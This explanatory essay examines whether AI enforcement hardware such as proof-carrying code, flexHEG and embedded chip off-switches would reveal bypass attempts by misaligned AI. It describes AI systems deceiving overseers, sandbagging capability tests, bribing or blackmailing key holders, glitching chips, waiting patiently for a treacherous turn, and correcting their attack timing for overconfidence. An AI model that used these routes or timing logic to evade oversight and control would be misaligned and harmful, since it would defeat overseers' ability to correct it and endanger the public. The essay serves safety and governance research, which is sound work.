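# Would attempts to bypass AI enforcement hardware give warning, or would a patient system wait?

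## What enforcement hardware is and how an AI might get round it

Enforcement hardware means chips or devices that carry out a computation or action only if it comes with a valid proof, licence or signature. A GPU (the kind of processor used to train and run large AI models) might block a program that lacks a safety certificate, and a DNA synthesis machine might block an unapproved sequence. AI safety researchers propose such devices because a hardware check does not depend on the software it checks behaving well. This matters most with a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and may be capable enough to hide them.

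### Proofs, contracts and a small checker

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out the most ambitious version of the idea. Its basic unit is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. This is software that carries a formal mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a specification, which is an exact statement of what a program must or must not do. A specification might say, for instance, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a specification before allowing an action. Provably compliant hardware is enforcement hardware that itself provably meets a formal specification. The paper's examples range from a lock that opens only for the correct key to a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code. Provable meta-contracts control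 how anyone may create or change the other contracts, for example through a voting rule.

The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can take great ingenuity or a lot of computing. A checker only has to go through the proof line by line and confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes up 300 lines of Python. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short conference talk, Tegmark (2023) gives the figure as 350 lines and compares checking a proof to confirming that something pulled from a haystack is a needle. People can read and test a program of that size themselves, so they can let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, provided that it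 never writes the checker.

Suppose an AI agent in a data centre writes a program and submits it to run on a GPU whose specification forbids any program to send data to an address outside an approved list. The request would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent submits the program together with a proof that the program never sends data to an unlisted address.
2. The checker works out, from the program and the specification, the exact statement that needs proving. The agent cannot swap in an easier one.
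3. The checker reads the proof line by line. If every line holds and the last line is the required statement, the GPU runs the program.
4. Suppose instead that the program contains a branch that opens a connection to an outside server on one rare input. The required statement is then false, and sound rules of proof do not lead to false statements, so at least one line of the agent's proof must fail. The checker stops at that line and the GPU does not run the program.

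The GPU checks only whether a program has a valid proof, so no one has to work out why the agent wrote that branch. The GPU would also refuse a harmless program whose proof contains an error. Whether the device then reports the refused request or drops it silently is a separate design choice.

Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem to them "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". AI tools would first have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. Human engineers have produced proofs for whole pieces of system software, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), but only with what the paper calls "gargantuan effort".

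### Nearer-term designs

Other proposals use rules and licences that a simpler device can check, instead of requiring a proof about every program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system called flexHEG. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone interferes with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

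Enforcement is optional in this design, and the basic guarantee processor only helps an owner prove claims about how a chip has been used. Whoever controls the firmware, from a single owner to a group of states, can add rules that block some uses, such as a rule that large computations need an unexpired licence. The processor can also stop the chip if the owner fails to install a required firmware update, say every three months. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering companion to that overview, note that the type of enclosure needed depends on the purpose. Verifying past use requires only that tampering leave evidence, while guaranteeing future use requires the enclosure to disable the chip before the attacker gets through.

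*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a narrower mechanism, the embedded off-switch. Thousands of small "security blocks" are scattered across each AI chip, each controlling a minor but necessary operation such as addition or data routing. The chip is off by default, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. When the power comes on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, who might be a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the circuit, and increases the allowance if the signature is valid. Each authorised operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.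 An old licence can't be reused, because the nonce has changed.

Petrie calculates that 10,000 such blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging nearby circuits. But unlike a proof, a licence of this kind shows only that somebody approved the use of the chip, and nothing about the program.

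### How much of it exists

As of early December 2026, these designs are proposals and early prototypes. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, said that a flexHEG proof of concept was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but was not meant to meet the full security requirements. IFP, an American think tank, has called for a three-year programme of around $30 million to produce a prototype that works in a relevant environment. Industry would still have to develop the finished product. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers as an open challenge. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. With about a year left, the United States Congress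 is still debating a much weaker requirement.

That requirement is in the Chip Security Act, a bill responding to the smuggling of AI chips into China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, and in July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. On 4 December, The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) described Congress as still considering it. The bill would make it possible to locate chips but not to switch them off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out, drawing on MIT Technology Review. According to the same article, Representative Bill Foster intends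 to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was already planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting up.

Nvidia has taken a similarly limited step. On 30 November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it tracks chips and does not block computations. So there is no record of AI systems attacking deployed enforcement hardware, and arguments about how they would behave have to draw on theory, security engineering and how AI systems respond to other kinds of barriers.

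### Five bypass routes

A bypass route is a way round the hardware. There are five, and only one of them involves beating the device itself.

1. Defeating the device. Many chips have a feature called Secure Boot, which lets them run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. An attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the supply voltage at the instant when the chip checks the signature. On a chip without protection against this, Petrie and Aarne explain, the check can wrongly pass.
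2. Using older chips that lack the hardware. An AI might copy itself to a server that someone bought before the rules came in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development: one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 for the older generation to stop being useful. The older chips would still work after that, so a system that can make do with less computing power would keep this route for longer.
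3. Making new chips. An AI might set up a front company and order processors with the guarantee processor left out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain concentrated in a few firms, with TSMC making the chips, Nvidia designing them and ASML among the makers of the equipment, so an order for advanced chips would probably have to pass through one of these.
4. Acting through people. Tegmark and Omohundro think it likely that advanced AIs will be able to manipulate humans by "persuasion, bribery or blackmail". The obvious target is an employee with access to the key that signs licences, because whoever holds that key can issue any number of valid ones. Petrie's countermeasure is to make several independent parties sign together, which raises the number of people an AI would have to win over.
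5. Exploiting a gap in the specification. A rule might say that training must stop if a model scores above some threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. A model that deliberately scores low satisfies the rule as written, and training goes on. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to make such tests robust when someone has trained a model to underperform.

The routes can combine. An AI has no hands, so it would also need a person or a robot to carry out most physical attacks on a chip. The published threat models contain little about this because they mainly concern human attackers. The main adversary in Petrie's threat model, for example, is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A misaligned AI, by contrast, might already be running inside the data centre with legitimate access to the machines, and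 it might need far fewer chips.

### Prevention, and warning as the fallback

Tegmark and Omohundro present their hardware as a means of prevention rather than an alarm. They claim that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They compare the guarantee to a law of physics, saying a non-compliant program could no more run on the hardware than a perpetual motion machine could run in the physical world. If the guarantee holds in full, noticing an attempt to bypass the hardware matters little for safety, because the attempt will fail anyway.

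Whether it holds in full depends on what the proof covers. A specification can leave out something that matters, and then a valid proof establishes the wrong thing. A proof about a chip is strictly about a mathematical model of the chip, so if the model ignores supply voltage, the proof doesn't rule out attacks that manipulate the voltage. Even a perfect device can't control chips that lack it, or stop a person who can authorise an exception from doing so. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this. They want chip factories and supply chains under the same controls, and their list of unsolved problems includes a practical formalism for provably compliant hardware and a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

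They also argue that a partial result is not good enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property that holds in all of them can be proved, at least in principle. If no proof exists, the property can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how. This reasoning is sound for a finite model, but it applies only if no proof exists, not if nobody has found one yet. It implies that hardware with an incomplete guarantee may well have a hole that a capable adversary can use.

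The warning argument applies to that situation, and three terms are used in making it. A circumvention attempt is any step an AI takes to get a forbidden result by getting past, going around or doing without the enforcement hardware, whether or not the step succeeds. A message offering money to the holder of a signing key would count. A tripwire is a mechanism that is useful because it reveals an attempt, even if it does not stop the attempt. A patient adversary is a misaligned system that complies until it judges its chance of success high enough to act.

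Some argue that enforcement hardware is worth having even if an AI can beat it, because a misaligned AI would have to attempt a bypass, and people could detect the attempt and respond. Others argue that a patient adversary would comply until a bypass was sure to work, so any warning would come too late to be useful.

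## The case that enforcement forces detectable attempts

Nobody appears to have published the full argument that enforcement hardware gives warning. It combines research on detecting tampered chips with a wider debate about warning shots, which are failed or limited attacks that alert people to a dangerous AI before an attack succeeds. The argument has five premises.

1. Enforcement removes the quiet way to do harm. A forbidden program no longer runs just because someone submits it.
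2. The ways that remain require unusual acts, such as bribing a key holder or ordering chips that lack the guarantee processor.
3. At least one misaligned system will try such an act before it is able to succeed.
4. People will notice the failed attempt.
5. One sighting will tell defenders something about every similar system.

In the data centre described earlier, the GPUs won't run any program that sends data to an unlisted address. On ordinary GPUs, a misaligned AI could hide a program that copies it to an outside server among thousands of legitimate jobs. On these GPUs the program doesn't run, so the AI writes to an engineer who holds a signing key and offers her money. She reports the message. The developer now knows that this model will try to get around the rules, and can examine every other copy.

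### What the hardware contributes

Enforcement stops an AI from doing harm unnoticed only where the rules cover that harm. Petrie and colleagues point out that a flexHEG device cannot detect how someone uses the result of a computation. If an AI uses the chips to search for weaknesses in a computer system, the work looks the same whether the aim is to repair or exploit them. An AI that can do harm through permitted computations does not need to attempt a bypass. Petrie and colleagues also expect that determined actors will always find some computing power outside the scheme, and they leave it to intelligence agencies to discover stockpiles of chips without the hardware. An AI that used such chips would not set off any alarm in the flexHEG devices.

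The argument is stronger for physical attacks on the device. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, comes closest to making it for hardware. It starts from the common view among hardware security experts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its firmware checks. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection, so even a successful attack can leave evidence.

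*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this property tamper evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes self-destroying chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement, so one enclosure could both block tampering and reveal it. These papers support the case for warning only where an AI gets a person or a robot to tamper with a chip.

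An attempt also gives warning only if someone checks for it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video surveillance and short-notice inspections of randomly chosen chips. Suppose inspectors examine 300 of a site's 10,000 chips. The chance that they pick at least one tampered chip is about 95 per cent if an attacker has tampered with 100, but only about 26 per cent if the attacker needed just 10. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching a secret national project than at catching an AI that can make do with a few chips. Inspection also happens after the tampering, so it gives useful warning only if the attack failed or if the inspectors arrive before the AI has used the unlocked chips.

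Other failed attempts would show up in a company's own records, and outsiders might never hear of them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning shot. It also cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who cautioned that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents they contain internally. A refused program or a strange message to a key holder would usually be an internal incident.

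### titotal's simulation

The case depends mainly on the premise that some system will act too early. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) defends this premise most fully in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. Leeroy Jenkins was a video-game player who charged into a fight while his team was still planning, and got them all killed. In titotal's view, a large group of misaligned AIs would probably include one like him, because general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement. A digital copy of a gullible bricklayer's mind would count as a general AI and could be very valuable to the building trade, but its plans for taking over the world would be poor. Even a competent system would find the timing hard to judge, because it would have to forecast how people everywhere would respond, and experiments would risk exposing it.

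The simulation begins with 1,000 misaligned systems that all prepare in secret. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs to reach a good chance of victory, say 80 per cent, and attacks when that time is up. The true figure is 10 years, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12. The systems are right on average, but the most optimistic one attacks first. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never came close to 10.

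With 10 systems, the most common time rose to 7.5 years, and the first attacker was still almost never ready. With three systems, titotal found a decent chance that the first attack would be on time and an equal chance that it would be at least four years early.

A standard result in statistics explains these numbers. Suppose n systems make independent estimates from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected value of the lowest estimate is

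m − s × e(n),

where e(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 3.24 for 1,000 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 0.85 for 3. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected time of the first attack is therefore 3.5 years for 1,000 systems, 6.9 for 10 and 8.3 for 3.

These averages are a little lower than titotal's figures because titotal gives the most common time, and a few very early attacks pull the average down. For the run with three systems, the formula gives a 12.5 per cent chance that all three estimates are 10 years or more, and about a 7 per cent chance that at least one is 6 years or less. So a fully prepared first attack is nearly twice as likely as one that is at least four years early, whereas titotal thought the two were equally likely.

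Because e(n) grows very slowly, a hundredfold increase in the number of systems, from 10 to 1,000, only roughly doubles the gap between the first attack and the right time. Doubling the standard deviation has about the same effect. If the systems were much better forecasters, with a standard deviation of six months, the first of 1,000 would attack at about 8.4 years. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a system might correct for its own overconfidence.

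### New systems that improve over time

All the systems in the basic simulation exist from the start. In another version, titotal released them one after another over five years. The preparation time they actually needed fell from 10 years for the earliest to 1 year for the latest, and the standard deviation of their estimates fell from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker acted 7.6 years too early. The more capable systems arrived too late to attack before the reckless early ones did.

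The AI won one version, in which titotal spread the releases over 50 years, with the required preparation time falling from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation from 10 years to 0.1. The first attack came from a system that was released late and was ready. When titotal reduced the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

The difference comes from how large an error an early system must make to attack first. In the 50-year version, the last system appears in year 50, needs one year, and attacks in about year 51. The first system should attack in year 100. To attack before year 51, it would have to be 49 years too optimistic, an error of nearly five standard deviations with a chance of less than one in a million. If the initial preparation time is 70 years, an error of 19 years is enough. That is 1.9 standard deviations and has a chance of about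 3 per cent, and other early systems have similar chances. In the five-year version, the last system attacks in about year 6 and the first should attack in year 10, so an error of only 1.3 standard deviations is enough.

Warning is therefore likely when early systems' errors are large compared with the gap between when they should attack and the earlier date when later systems will. Warning is unlikely when early systems know they are decades away from success and later ones improve quickly. titotal considers the 50-year case improbable, and adds that it would at least give people longer to uncover the plots. titotal also accepts that the reasoning fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within a very short time, unless weaker systems have already attacked.

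### An early attack can still succeed

The simulation produces only dates. Whether an early attack fails depends on how the chance of success grows with preparation. If, for illustration, that chance rises in a straight line from zero at the start to 80 per cent at year 10, an attack at 3.5 years would succeed 28 per cent of the time and one at 8 years 64 per cent. If success requires every part of a plan to be in place, the chance at 3.5 years would be far lower.

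Safety depends on the warning yield, which is the probability that defenders detect a failed attempt before any attempt succeeds. Suppose they notice nine out of ten failed attempts. On the straight-line assumption, a first attack at 3.5 years has a 0.72 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent, chance of giving a warning. For a first attack at 8 years, the chance is about 32 per cent. These figures slightly understate the yield, because an attacker whose failure goes unnoticed might try again and be caught. Still, a delay of a few years can halve the warning yield, even if the first attacker still acts prematurely.

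### When systems make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the systems' errors are independent. This is doubtful for AI systems whose training data and methods are much the same. If one overestimates the security of chip factories, the others may well do so too.

To allow for this, split each system's error into a part that all the systems share and a part of its own. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two systems, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. The shared part moves every estimate up or down together, so it doesn't help any one system get ahead of the others. Only the individual part does that, and its standard deviation is s × √(1 − r). The expected time of the first attack becomes

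m − s × √(1 − r) × e(n).

With titotal's values of 10 and 2, this gives the following expected times in years.

| Correlation between errors | 1,000 systems | 10 systems | 3 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a thousand systems give about as much advance warning on average as four independent ones. The error they share has a standard deviation of about 1.9 years, so sometimes the whole group is too cautious. In about one case in seven, none of the thousand systems moves before year 10. The chance of that is practically zero when the errors are independent.

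No one has measured this correlation in AIs' estimates of their own chances of success. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which different models answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so in 97 per cent of such cases on one set of questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so in more than 99 per cent, although they had no publicly known link. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

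The earlier *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked at random among each question's nine wrong answers, about 23 per cent would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, so a shared "error" may be a sensible response to a bad question.

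An agreement rate on exam questions can't be used directly as r in the formula, because a multiple-choice test offers far fewer ways to be wrong than a forecast about a bypass does. Still, independent errors look like a poor assumption even for models from different companies. And if errors become more alike as models become more accurate, the most capable systems would be the least likely to include one that acts much too early.

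### Will AI systems be alike?

In 2020 the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated this. Hubinger expected the first advanced AI systems to resemble each other closely, including in how well their goals match human intentions. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies, and most other organisations would buy access instead of training their own. Competitors would imitate whatever had worked, because failed training runs are expensive. Developers would also build later systems from earlier ones, or with their help, which would pass on the same flaws.

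If that is right, misaligned systems have less reason to hurry. A system might act early to avoid being replaced by one with different goals, but Hubinger thought the replacement would probably have similar goals. Systems with the same goals could also wait for the best moment and then act together. He therefore expected no warning shot for deception, meaning no case where a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm while trying to avoid detection.

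Shah agreed that the learning algorithms would probably be alike but doubted that the data for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, would be. A model that a bank has fine-tuned to detect fraud might end up with different goals from one that a laboratory has fine-tuned to design proteins. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mainly determines which task it performs and doesn't change its underlying goals. Shah also doubted that similar systems would cooperate so easily. Humans are very similar to one another and still fail to reach agreements, and even two identical systems can conflict if each wants resources for itself.

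They also disagreed about what would count as a warning. Shah pointed out that people deceive each other over small matters all the time, long before any of them could take over the world, and he saw no reason why AI systems would be different. He gave rough probabilities, assuming that AI abilities grow without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems are capable of each kind of harm. He gave a 95 per cent chance of minor deception, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under the rug although it knows the owner would object. He gave 90 per cent for conduct comparable to crimes like embezzlement, 60 per cent for major damage, and only 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

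An AI with no larger plan could try to reuse an expired licence just to finish a job it was given. A well-designed enforcement device could record that attempt even if it caused no harm. Smaller goals also need less preparation. As titotal argues about people who misuse AI, far more of them want to steal a fortune than to rule the world, and stealing a fortune is easier. So Shah's case for frequent minor warnings carries over well to hardware, but it doesn't answer Hubinger's worry about systems with a large goal, which they would put at risk by breaking a rule for something small.

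### How many systems are a thousand copies?

The number n in the formula is easy to overstate. A developer might run a thousand copies of one model, but if every copy received the same information and made the same calculation, they would all choose the same date to attack. They would count as one system in the formula, and the expected first attack would be at year 10.

Real copies differ somewhat. One might work in a chip company's design software and learn that an inspection is due, while another handles customer complaints and doesn't know. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can lead to different plans. These differences make the copies' behavior less correlated, but they don't remove a mistake that comes from their shared training.

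Variety between models has a larger effect on when the first attack comes. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.9 between copies of one model and are independent between different models. A thousand copies of a single model would then make their first attack after about 8 years on average, and ten models with a hundred copies each after about 5.5 years. titotal counts successive versions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as separate systems, and suggests that a premature attack by one version might stop a company from building a later one that could have succeeded. Counting versions separately is reasonable if they judge their chances differently, but less so if developers train each version on the outputs of the previous one, since mistakes could then carry over.

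### What one sighting reveals about the rest

When AI systems are similar to one another, an early attempt is less likely, but engineers who catch one learn more about the other systems. If they catch one of a thousand copies bribing a key holder, they have good reason to suspect the other 999. Catching a system that has nothing in common with the others would show them how one attack works and perhaps which part of the hardware needs repair, but not much about the other systems' goals.

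The two premises are in partial tension, because an early attempt requires systems to differ in their judgement about when to act, while learning from it requires them to have similar goals. Both could be true of copies that share a training process but work in different places with different information. Hubinger's view of fine-tuning would even favour this combination, if fine-tuning leaves goals unchanged but gives models different knowledge. A world in which a few companies each sell one model to thousands of customers would fit fairly well, provided that the customers' uses differ enough to affect the models' judgement.

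Detecting one system might also change what the others do. titotal imagines a factory-building AI that gets caught setting up a secret biological laboratory. When the news breaks, several dozen other systems attack at once because they expect people to find them next. In the story they all fail, but dozens of people die, and the warning becomes stronger. That outcome depends on how unprepared the systems are. If ten systems each had an independent 28 per cent chance of success, all ten would fail only about 4 per cent of the time. Defenders already on alert would lower each system's chance, but they would have to lower it to about 1 per cent or less to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

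## The case that a strategic system would wait

Critics of the warning argument reject its third premise, that at least one misaligned system will try an unusual act before it can succeed. They can accept that enforcement hardware leaves an AI with only conspicuous ways to do harm, but a capable system would then have good reason to do nothing conspicuous until it expected to win.

### The treacherous turn

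In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, cooperates better as it becomes more intelligent, and attacks without warning to pursue its own goals once it is strong enough. A weak AI has reason to cooperate even if it doesn't share its developers' goals, because they will then keep running it and give it more freedom. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021), Bostrom concludes that good behaviour in a sandbox, meaning a closed test environment, cannot show developers whether an AI shares their goals.

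Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that people who discover that an AI is misaligned will often shut it down or modify it, so an AI that wants to avoid this has a reason to hide its misalignment. He contrasts such an AI with an aeroplane, which doesn't try to deceive anyone about when it will crash.

Bostrom also describes how a good safety record could mislead people. In his scenario, early driverless trucks crash and early military drones kill civilians, but smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Better judgement does reduce accidents, but the trend is little evidence of how a system that can choose when to misbehave will act. Similarly, if GPUs with enforcement hardware refused fewer programs each year, this might only mean that AI systems had become better at writing valid proofs.

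Two variations on the story make a compliance record even harder to interpret. An AI that expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals may not mind being shut down. Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure trust the next system more. An AI might also be sincere for years and then discover a better way to achieve its goal. In Bostrom's example, a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives good advice and earns money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. If it is too weak to get away with this, it hides the idea.

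Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the conclusion most bluntly in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." The claim is limited to superintelligences, and their answer to the question in the title is "Maybe". They think an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it at the last moment, so any warning would come from a much less capable AI. This is compatible with titotal's simulation, in which reckless early systems attack first. The disagreement is about whether a weak system's failure would reveal much about a strong one.

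The critics' argument can hold even if AI abilities improve gradually. A treacherous turn takes at least three skills: deceiving people, judging the chances of success, and overpowering people. If the first two mature before the third, the first serious attempt will come from a system that knows it can succeed. But if systems learn to judge their chances last, some will act too early.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, since a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. According to the Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, people sometimes call his alternative a "sordid stumble". His objection has some force if a system has to pretend to share human values in every conversation, but less if it only has to comply with a precise rule. A patient adversary in the data centre can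 submit legitimate programs with valid proofs for years without having to lie.

### Why visible enforcement may make waiting easier

The agent in the data centre has to know a rule to write a proof that its program obeys it. It can also know exactly how the device will decide, because a checker of a few hundred lines is small enough for the agent to run its own copy and test a proof before submitting it. A careful system would therefore never need to submit a proof that fails. With Petrie's embedded off-switch, it would know without any test that an old licence won't match a new nonce.

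Ordinary monitoring software is less predictable than hardware with a published specification, because an AI has to guess which actions the software flags. Sometimes it will guess wrong, and these mistakes are a large part of what an alarm could catch. A published specification prevents many of them, but it doesn't prevent mistakes on other bypass routes, such as misjudging whether a particular engineer will accept a bribe.

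The consequences of failure also affect when a system acts. Suppose a system values a successful bypass at 100 and continued compliance at 40. If a failed attempt only leads to closer supervision, which it values at 30, an attempt is worthwhile on average once the chance of success exceeds about 14 per cent. If developers would instead respond by retraining every copy, which the system values at 0, the chance has to exceed 40 per cent. The harsher response therefore deters attempts with a chance of success between 14 and 40 per cent, most of which would have failed and so could have given a warning.

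So using hardware to deter attempts conflicts somewhat with using it to reveal them. Deterrence still has value, because forbidden programs don't run while the system waits. Designers could also publish the rules but keep some alarms secret, for example by not disclosing which refused requests the device reports. A system that suspected this would probably be more cautious, but it would find it harder to tell which steps were safe.

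### Correcting for overconfidence

The argument for early attempts relies on the most optimistic system acting first. A sufficiently thoughtful system could anticipate this. Economists call this problem the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the winner is often the one that most overestimated the amount of oil, so experienced bidders offer less than their own estimates suggest.

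titotal's simulation leaves this correction out, but it is easy to add. Suppose one of the 1,000 systems estimates that it needs four years of preparation. When the four years are up, it sees that none of the other 999 has attacked. If the others also attack as soon as their own estimates run out, all of their estimates must be longer. The system now knows that its estimate is the lowest of a thousand. With titotal's numbers, the lowest of a thousand estimates is on average about 6.5 years too low. If it has no other information about the true figure, it should wait until about year 10.5.

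If every system adds 6.5 years to its estimate, the average first attack moves from year 3.5 to year 10. The first attacker is still early about 45 per cent of the time, but by more than a year only about 9 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, the correction removes most of the advance warning.

The systems need to know a lot to make this correction, including how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be. If there are 1,000 systems but each believes there are 10, each will add about 3.1 years, and the first attack will come at about year 6.6. Nearly all of the systems also have to make the correction. If 10 of the 1,000 don't, the first attack will usually come from one of those 10, at about year 6.9, which still leaves an average of three years' warning.

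Systems that share a mistake can't correct for it by watching each other. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, each system should add only about two years to its wait, because the errors they don't share are small. The first attack again comes at year 10 on average, but the shared error can make it much earlier or later. It comes at least two years early in about 15 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent when errors are independent. Similar errors made very early attacks less likely before the systems added this delay, but afterwards shared overconfidence is the main reason a group of careful systems might still act too soon.

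It therefore matters how many AI systems would be naive. One contributor to the online discussion *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* compares the situation to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several actors can act alone and the most optimistic one does. The contributor thinks the effect could matter with 500 AIs but less so with five, and doubts it will be very strong overall, mainly because developers and competition will tend to select against AIs with poorly calibrated judgement.

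*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that all systems would correct their estimates successfully. AI abilities are uneven, so a model that excels in some areas may overestimate itself in others, especially in unfamiliar situations. It might understand the winner's curse perfectly but have no idea how quickly a data centre's guards respond, so it would know to add something to its estimate but not how much.

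### What retraining selects for

Developers who catch a system trying to bypass the hardware will probably retrain it, and this could change how the next attempt looks. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that penalising warning signs "would likely select for patience".

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by rewarding behaviour that human evaluators like. Alex learns to do whatever earns the most reward, which usually means appearing safe. If Alex misjudges its chances and Magma catches it bypassing a security measure, Magma penalises the action, along with similar ones it finds in past records, and then trains Alex on artificial situations that might provoke the same behaviour. Cotra expects this to reduce detectable misbehaviour dramatically. But the training would only teach Alex to avoid actions that people might discover and punish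 later, so a takeover quick enough to prevent any punishment would still earn the most reward.

Cotra's conclusion depends on her stated assumptions that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can and takes only simple safety measures. She calls this scenario simplified and says it isn't the future she considers most likely. Her argument also covers only penalties. It doesn't show that a developer would get the same result if it stopped, found out why the attempt happened and changed the training method.

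Selection can produce concealment even in programs that can't plan. Muehlhauser retells a case from about 20 years earlier. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent did.

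Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When he made the inputs random, some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any organism as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

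Like this last solution, enforcement hardware checks every program that runs, not just a sample in a test environment, so recognising a test doesn't help a forbidden program get through. But the hardware only applies its specification, so it doesn't remove a system that is disposed to break the rules but hasn't yet tried. Retraining after each detected attempt is more like Ofria's original test, because it acts only on what developers can see. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide the monitored behaviour instead of giving it up.

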